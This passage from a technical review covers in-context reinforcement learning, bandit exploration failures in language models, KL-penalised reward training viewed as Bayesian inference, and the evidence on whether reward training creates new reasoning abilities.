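Temporal-difference learning improves such estimates by comparing neighbouring states. Suppose the current estimates are 5 for one state and 6 for the next, the reward between them is 1 and the discount is 0.9. The first estimate should then be closer to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the error is 1.4. The version that He and colleagues use also applies corrections to other states, in proportion to their similarity. For states x and y, the similarity is

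exp(x · y / δ)

where δ controls how strongly it depends on the match between them. They give explicit weights with which each transformer layer carries out one round of these corrections on all the transitions in the context. The weights don't depend on the environment.

The same network can therefore estimate values in different domains if this measure of similarity suits all of them. In Bayesian terms, the measure acts as a prior because it determines which patterns of value the network can fit easily. He et al. tested the construction on robot-arm problems, and the temporal-difference error converged as the theory predicts. When a network trained on one domain failed on another, they traced the failure to a mismatch in the similarity measure.

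"Domain" has a narrower meaning here than in *VINTIX II*. He and colleagues use it for problems such as pressing a button or placing an object on a shelf, all from the Meta-World collection, which *VINTIX II* counts as a single domain. The network also doesn't choose actions, so it never has to explore. Because the proof supplies the weights, it doesn't show how many environments, or what kinds, training would need to find them.

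### Is reinforcement learning missing a general prior?

In *Position* (June 2026), Zighem and Vie argue that researchers should design the distribution of training environments as deliberately as they design networks. Researchers already do this for prior-data fitted networks. Synthetic environments are as easy to generate as synthetic tables of data, but most work on in-context reinforcement learning uses hand-picked families such as bandits, mazes or robot tasks. Bayesian researchers proposed general priors over rewards and transitions around 2000, but Zighem and Vie argue that later work largely dropped the idea.

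They add that small environments have a compact sufficient statistic. For each state and action, it contains the number of tries, the average reward and the frequency of each next state. For an environment with 25 states and four actions, the statistic has 100 rows of 27 numbers, however many episodes the agent has seen.

To test the approach, researchers trained a network only on random environments with up to a few dozen states, then applied it to standard problems without further training. The table shows the median number of episodes each method took to converge.

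| Problem | Trained network | UCB-VI | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 6 | 16 | 469 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| Frozen lake | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

UCB-VI applies upper confidence bounds to environments with states. Q-learning is a standard method that learns the value of each action. In the frozen lake, the agent can slip into holes on its way to a goal.

The results show that a suitable prior can save a lot of exploration. They are weaker evidence for a general prior, because the random environments included grids in which most moves lead to neighbouring states, small penalties for each step, and rare rewards. The test problems share these features, while UCB-VI and Q-learning start without any built-in assumptions about them. A fairer test of generality would use environments whose structure the prior doesn't cover. Zighem and Vie leave open when a mistaken prior would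 mislead the network.

As in regression, a wider prior also worsens performance on familiar tasks. It is therefore useful to ask which environments should receive more weight, but one comparison with two standard methods isn't enough to show this.

### Language models that stop exploring

Nobody designed the range of environments in a language model's training data, so bandit problems help show what kind of reward learner that training produces. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now old models. In the main problem, the best of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.4.

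With the simplest prompt, in more than 60% of 500-round runs, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm after a few early rounds and never returned to it. In 50% of 100-round runs, it never chose the best arm during the second half, compared with 1% for Thompson sampling, 2% for UCB and 48% for a greedy method that always picks the arm with the highest average so far. When some prompts instead required a probability for each arm, GPT-4 kept choosing all five at similar rates and didn't concentrate on the better ones.

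The only set-up that worked combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of how often each arm had been pulled and its average reward, and written reasoning before each choice.

### Prior, inference or action rule?

A model could stop exploring because its prior is too narrow, it weighs the evidence incorrectly, or it always picks the arm that looks best. The last cause is enough on its own, as the earlier example of a greedy agent with uniform priors showed.

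The summary is a sufficient statistic for these bandits, so a Bayesian would make the same choices from the summary as from the full record. Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the summary in the successful set-up with the full record and ran each version 40 times. GPT-4 never chose the best arm in the second half of 12% of runs with the record and 3% of runs with the summary. That is about five runs versus one, so the difference could be chance, but it fits the later finding that language models weigh records and summaries differently.

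**Action rule.** A summary with the right statistics did not fix the problem on its own. Without the hint and the reasoning, GPT-4 made the greedy choice, the arm with the highest average, in 99% of rounds, and in six of ten runs it never chose the best arm in the second half. Adding the hint and reasoning reduced greedy choices to 69% and eliminated this failure.

Diagnosing the cause from single decisions is harder. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and the standard algorithms histories of 30 pulls and recorded the next choice. The results were inconclusive because how greedy even the standard algorithms looked depended on the method used to collect the history.

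*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about the prior, because it changed only the names of the arms. In the main test, three arms always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Some runs used random strings as names. Others used "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", or names that suggest a value through general knowledge, such as a farm's productive grassland and arid desert. In the misleading version, the best and worst arms swapped names.

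The table shows regret when the models recommended clothing, where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Model | Random names | Ranked names, helpful | Ranked names, misleading | General knowledge, helpful | General knowledge, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
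| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

UCB, which ignores the names, had a regret of 0.15. Qwen did almost as well with random names, so it could explore when the names didn't favour an arm. Its failure with misleading names must therefore come from the names' effect on its prior. OLMo, by contrast, did badly with random names too. Its regret was 0.47, close to the average of 0.5 from picking an arm at random and never changing. The names determined which arm it stayed with, but it rarely tried another arm whatever the names were.

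A model trained on ordinary text can reasonably rely on the label "Highest", because such labels are usually accurate there. But a reward of 25 from the arm with that label gives no direct information about the other two arms. A model that already treats the label as certain has no reason to try them, just as the sampler with the narrow prior has almost no reason to try B.

The models also explored much more when all the rewards were negative. A prior over the size of rewards could explain this. An agent that expects a reward of about zero from an untried arm has reason to stay with its first arm after a reward of 25 and to switch after a reward of −25. When Austin and colleagues forced the first choice and varied its reward between −2 and 2, Qwen and OLMo became much more likely to switch once the reward fell below zero.

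Warning the models that names might mislead usually increased exploration only slightly, while adding an instruction to explore had a larger effect. Both changes tended to help when names were misleading and hurt when they were helpful. The main tests had only ten runs per condition, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 0.01 and 0.90 is too large to dismiss for that reason. Larger models may behave differently.

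Another approach is to train a language model on the kind of problem it will face. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on randomly generated five-armed bandits. They trained some models to imitate written UCB calculations and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for good results or for choosing the same arm as UCB.

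On average, the trained models did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling. They also handled runs six times longer than the 50 pulls used in training, and different kinds of reward, especially after reinforcement learning. But they were more likely than the original models to abandon the best arm early. Those trained by reinforcement learning to match UCB often earned more reward than UCB because they explored less.

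The prompts already contained each arm's pulls and average reward, so difficulty reading a long history can't explain these failures. The training reward is a more likely cause. UCB usually picks the arm with the highest average (in 76% of rounds in the experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues), so a model can get most of the reward for matching UCB without copying its rarer exploratory choices. For models rewarded for their results, 50 pulls leave little time to benefit from exploring. Average reward can therefore improve even as more runs go badly wrong.

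An agent's choices alone often don't show whether it has a narrow prior or a greedy action rule, since either can keep it on one arm. Forcing some pulls of the neglected arm can distinguish the two. Suppose that in the two-armed example, A has paid 15 times in 24 pulls and B once in 2, and then two forced pulls of B both pay. A greedy agent with uniform priors now estimates 0.67 for B and 0.62 for A, so it switches to B. The sampler with the narrow prior still favours A by 6,561 to 1.

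## Does the prior still matter when rewards change the weights?

In-context reinforcement learning does not change a model's weights, so whatever the model learns from its rewards is lost when the context ends. In reward training, the model writes responses, a person or a program scores them, and an optimizer changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable for every later prompt. Many versions also penalize the model for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model before reward training. The reference policy then acts as a prior over responses rather than tasks.

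### The best policy under a penalty

For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the reference policy's probability of response y, π(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training with a penalty of strength β maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference policy. Now define a new distribution,

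π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π*(y)]

which is also how *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result. The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is a KL divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

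Suppose β is 0.25 and one answer has a reward of 1, while all others have 0. Training should then multiply the odds of the rewarded answer by e⁴, or about 55. If the answer's reference probability was 0.01, its odds rise from 1:99 to about 55:99, a probability of 0.36. If its reference probability was 0.000001, the new probability is about 0.00005. To give this rarer answer an even chance, β would have to fall to about 0.072.

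That calculation assumes the optimizer has the reward for every possible response, but in practice it receives rewards only for responses the model samples. Suppose the model samples 16 responses on each visit to a question. An answer with probability 0.01 appears on about 15% of visits, while one with probability 0.000001 has less than a 2% chance of appearing even once in 1,000 visits, unless training on other questions makes it more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each response's reward with the group's average, so if all 16 responses fail, none is reinforced.

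### Is a reward evidence?

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. Control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers had derived such exponential formulas by 2010, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Korbak, Perez and Buckley introduced the Bayesian interpretation of penalized language-model training in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They point out that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. With the penalty, training becomes variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for one close to the posterior.

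A reward is a score that somebody chose, not a probability, so it isn't a likelihood. We can turn it into one by inventing an event that occurs with probability exp((r − 1)/β). In the example, the event has probability 1 for the rewarded answer and 0.018 for the others, and Bayes' rule again gives 0.36. But nobody observes this event, and halving β would raise the result to 0.97 without any new information about which answer is right. Seeing the same reward again doesn't add evidence either, because further training only brings the model closer to the same optimum.

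Korbak and colleagues treat exponentiating the reward as one modelling choice among several. For a rule that can be checked, such as never using a curse word, they suggest giving offending responses zero probability and leaving the others in their original proportions, which is ordinary conditioning. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments, reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy.

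*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) extends this reading to in-context learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on supplied answers. Fan proves the formula for π*, assuming that β is positive, rewards are bounded above and the reference policy gives some probability to every response the trained model can produce. Fan also proves that fine-tuning on the reference policy's responses, each weighted by exp(r/β), minimizes the KL divergence from π* to the network. The link to in-context learning relies on Wakayama and Suzuki's result that the posterior predictive is the best in-context prediction.

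Fan's broader claim, that standard reward training approximates the same solution as weighted fine-tuning, has less support. Korbak and colleagues show that the reward objective measures the divergence in the other direction, from the network to π*. Both directions have the same optimum if the network can represent π* exactly. If it can't, weighted fine-tuning heavily penalizes the network for giving too little probability to responses that π* favours, while reward training mainly penalizes it for producing responses that are unlikely under π*.

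The experiments don't close this gap. None measured how close any of the trained models came to π*. Fan compared the directions in which different training methods changed the last two layers of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Two reward-training methods agreed almost perfectly under favourable conditions (cosine similarity 1.000), but GRPO and weighted fine-tuning had similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20. In a separate test on 256 mathematics problems, the model trained with a reward-weighted method solved 106, compared with 100 for ordinary fine-tuning and 97 for GRPO. These differences were too small to be statistically significant.

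### When the formula stops describing training

With a weak penalty, the prior barely restricts the optimum. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on unusually long reward training, used a β of 0.0001. For a reward of 1, exp(r/β) then has more than 4,000 digits, so the formula would make almost any answer with a realistic reference probability nearly certain. What the model learns then depends on which responses it samples and how far the optimizer gets.

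A weak penalty also makes it hard to tell whether training has reached the posterior. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective falls short of its maximum by exactly β times the KL divergence from π*. A shortfall of 0.01 therefore means a divergence of 0.04 nats when β is 0.25, but 100 nats when β is 0.0001. With a weak enough penalty, a model can score close to the maximum and still be far from the posterior.

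According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. Trained models can also stay close to their starting point without a strong penalty. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) approximated trained models by a linear expansion around their starting weights. The KL divergence between model and approximation was at most 0.125 for four reward-trained models and more than 12 for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The starting model can therefore shape the result in ways that β doesn't measure.

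NVIDIA also replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained model whenever progress stalled or validation scores fell, because a fixed reference would have penalized useful changes. In Bayesian terms, each reset makes the current posterior the next prior, which the same reward then updates again. In the earlier example, if every stage reached its optimum, the answer that started with probability 0.000001 would rise to 0.00005, 0.003, 0.14 and 0.90 over four stages. The original reference policy would still affect how long this took, but it would no longer set a fixed limit on the answer's probability.

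Chance events outside the model cause a different problem. Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0.5 or a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. With β = 0.25, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective gambles 23% of the time. An exact posterior that weights each complete outcome by exp(r/β) gambles 61% of the time, because the weighting also raises the probability of winning above 0.2. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* describes this posterior as risk-seeking. The two calculations agree when the model's own choices are the only source of chance, as when it writes a single answer to a fixed question.

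### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reward training teaches language models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. Most of the evidence uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks an answer or runs code against tests. The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

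In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reward-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The starting models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand to rule out lucky guesses, and concluded that reward training had made existing solutions easier to sample but reduced the range of problems the models could solve.

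Only the first half of this conclusion fits the Bayesian formula. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has 0, π* raises the probability of success on every question where it was between 0 and 1, so pass@k should never fall for any k. The losses must come from something the formula leaves out, such as limited sampling or the sharing of weights across all questions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the vulnerable questions were those the starting model rarely solved.

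Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their comparison of training methods. Adding one with a β of 0.001 lowered pass@128 without improving single-attempt accuracy. That penalty is very weak, since exp(1/0.001) is still about 10^434, so the result is little evidence of what a strong penalty would do.

One reply was that training had been too short. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer, and its average single-attempt score rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles, but such scores can't show whether an ability is new. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two models from that project with up to 16,384 samples per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved.

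Wu and colleagues also explain that "never solved" means only that a given number of samples didn't include a solution, since a language model normally gives every possible response some probability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model was right 96% of the time on one attempt and its starting model 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

The strongest case for a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of 100 test puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each, which suggests an average success rate below about 0.03%. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The team then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Complete solutions remained below 1%, but there were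 now enough for the all-or-nothing reward to reinforce, so the team switched back to that reward. After about 450 more steps with little progress, performance suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

This result is consistent with the formula because the partial-credit stage used a different reward and gave the next stage a better starting policy. But it shows that a low initial success rate need not limit what a model can learn from a sequence of rewards.

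Results from 2026 depend on the problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and measured the percentage of problems the model solved as the number of samples increased.

| Benchmark | Fewest samples: base | Fewest samples: trained | Most samples: base | Most samples: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
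| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so the final gaps there are two problems each, in opposite directions. The lead on BoxNet, a puzzle task, is harder to dismiss. In *AuXSpec* (2026), models write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 samples, the reward-trained model solved 33 of the 300 problems that its starting model did not, and the starting model solved one that the trained model did not. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew.

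Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on easy problems, hard problems or a full mathematics dataset. After 512 steps, pass@128 on OlympiadBench had risen slightly with hard problems, from 68.8% to 69.9%, but had fallen to 67.9% with the full set and 66.4% with easy problems. With longer training on hard problems, the model solved more and more of the problems it could not solve before training, but its overall pass@128 fell because it forgot how to solve easier ones. Such losses can hide the gains on familiar mathematics, where the starting model already solves most problems and so has more to forget than on unfamiliar tasks.

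Experiments that control pretraining test the role of the prior more directly. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reward training improved pass@128 only on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining, not on tasks that pretraining already covered or tasks too far beyond it. *LittleLearner* (2026) restricted pretraining to material up to the fifth year of US primary school. Supervised fine-tuning and reward training on material from all school years then improved the model's primary-school work but not its performance on more advanced topics. The same training did help a model with unrestricted pretraining. Sun and colleagues' model started closer to its goal, because it could already write programs that passed some of the tests, so partial credit could reward them.
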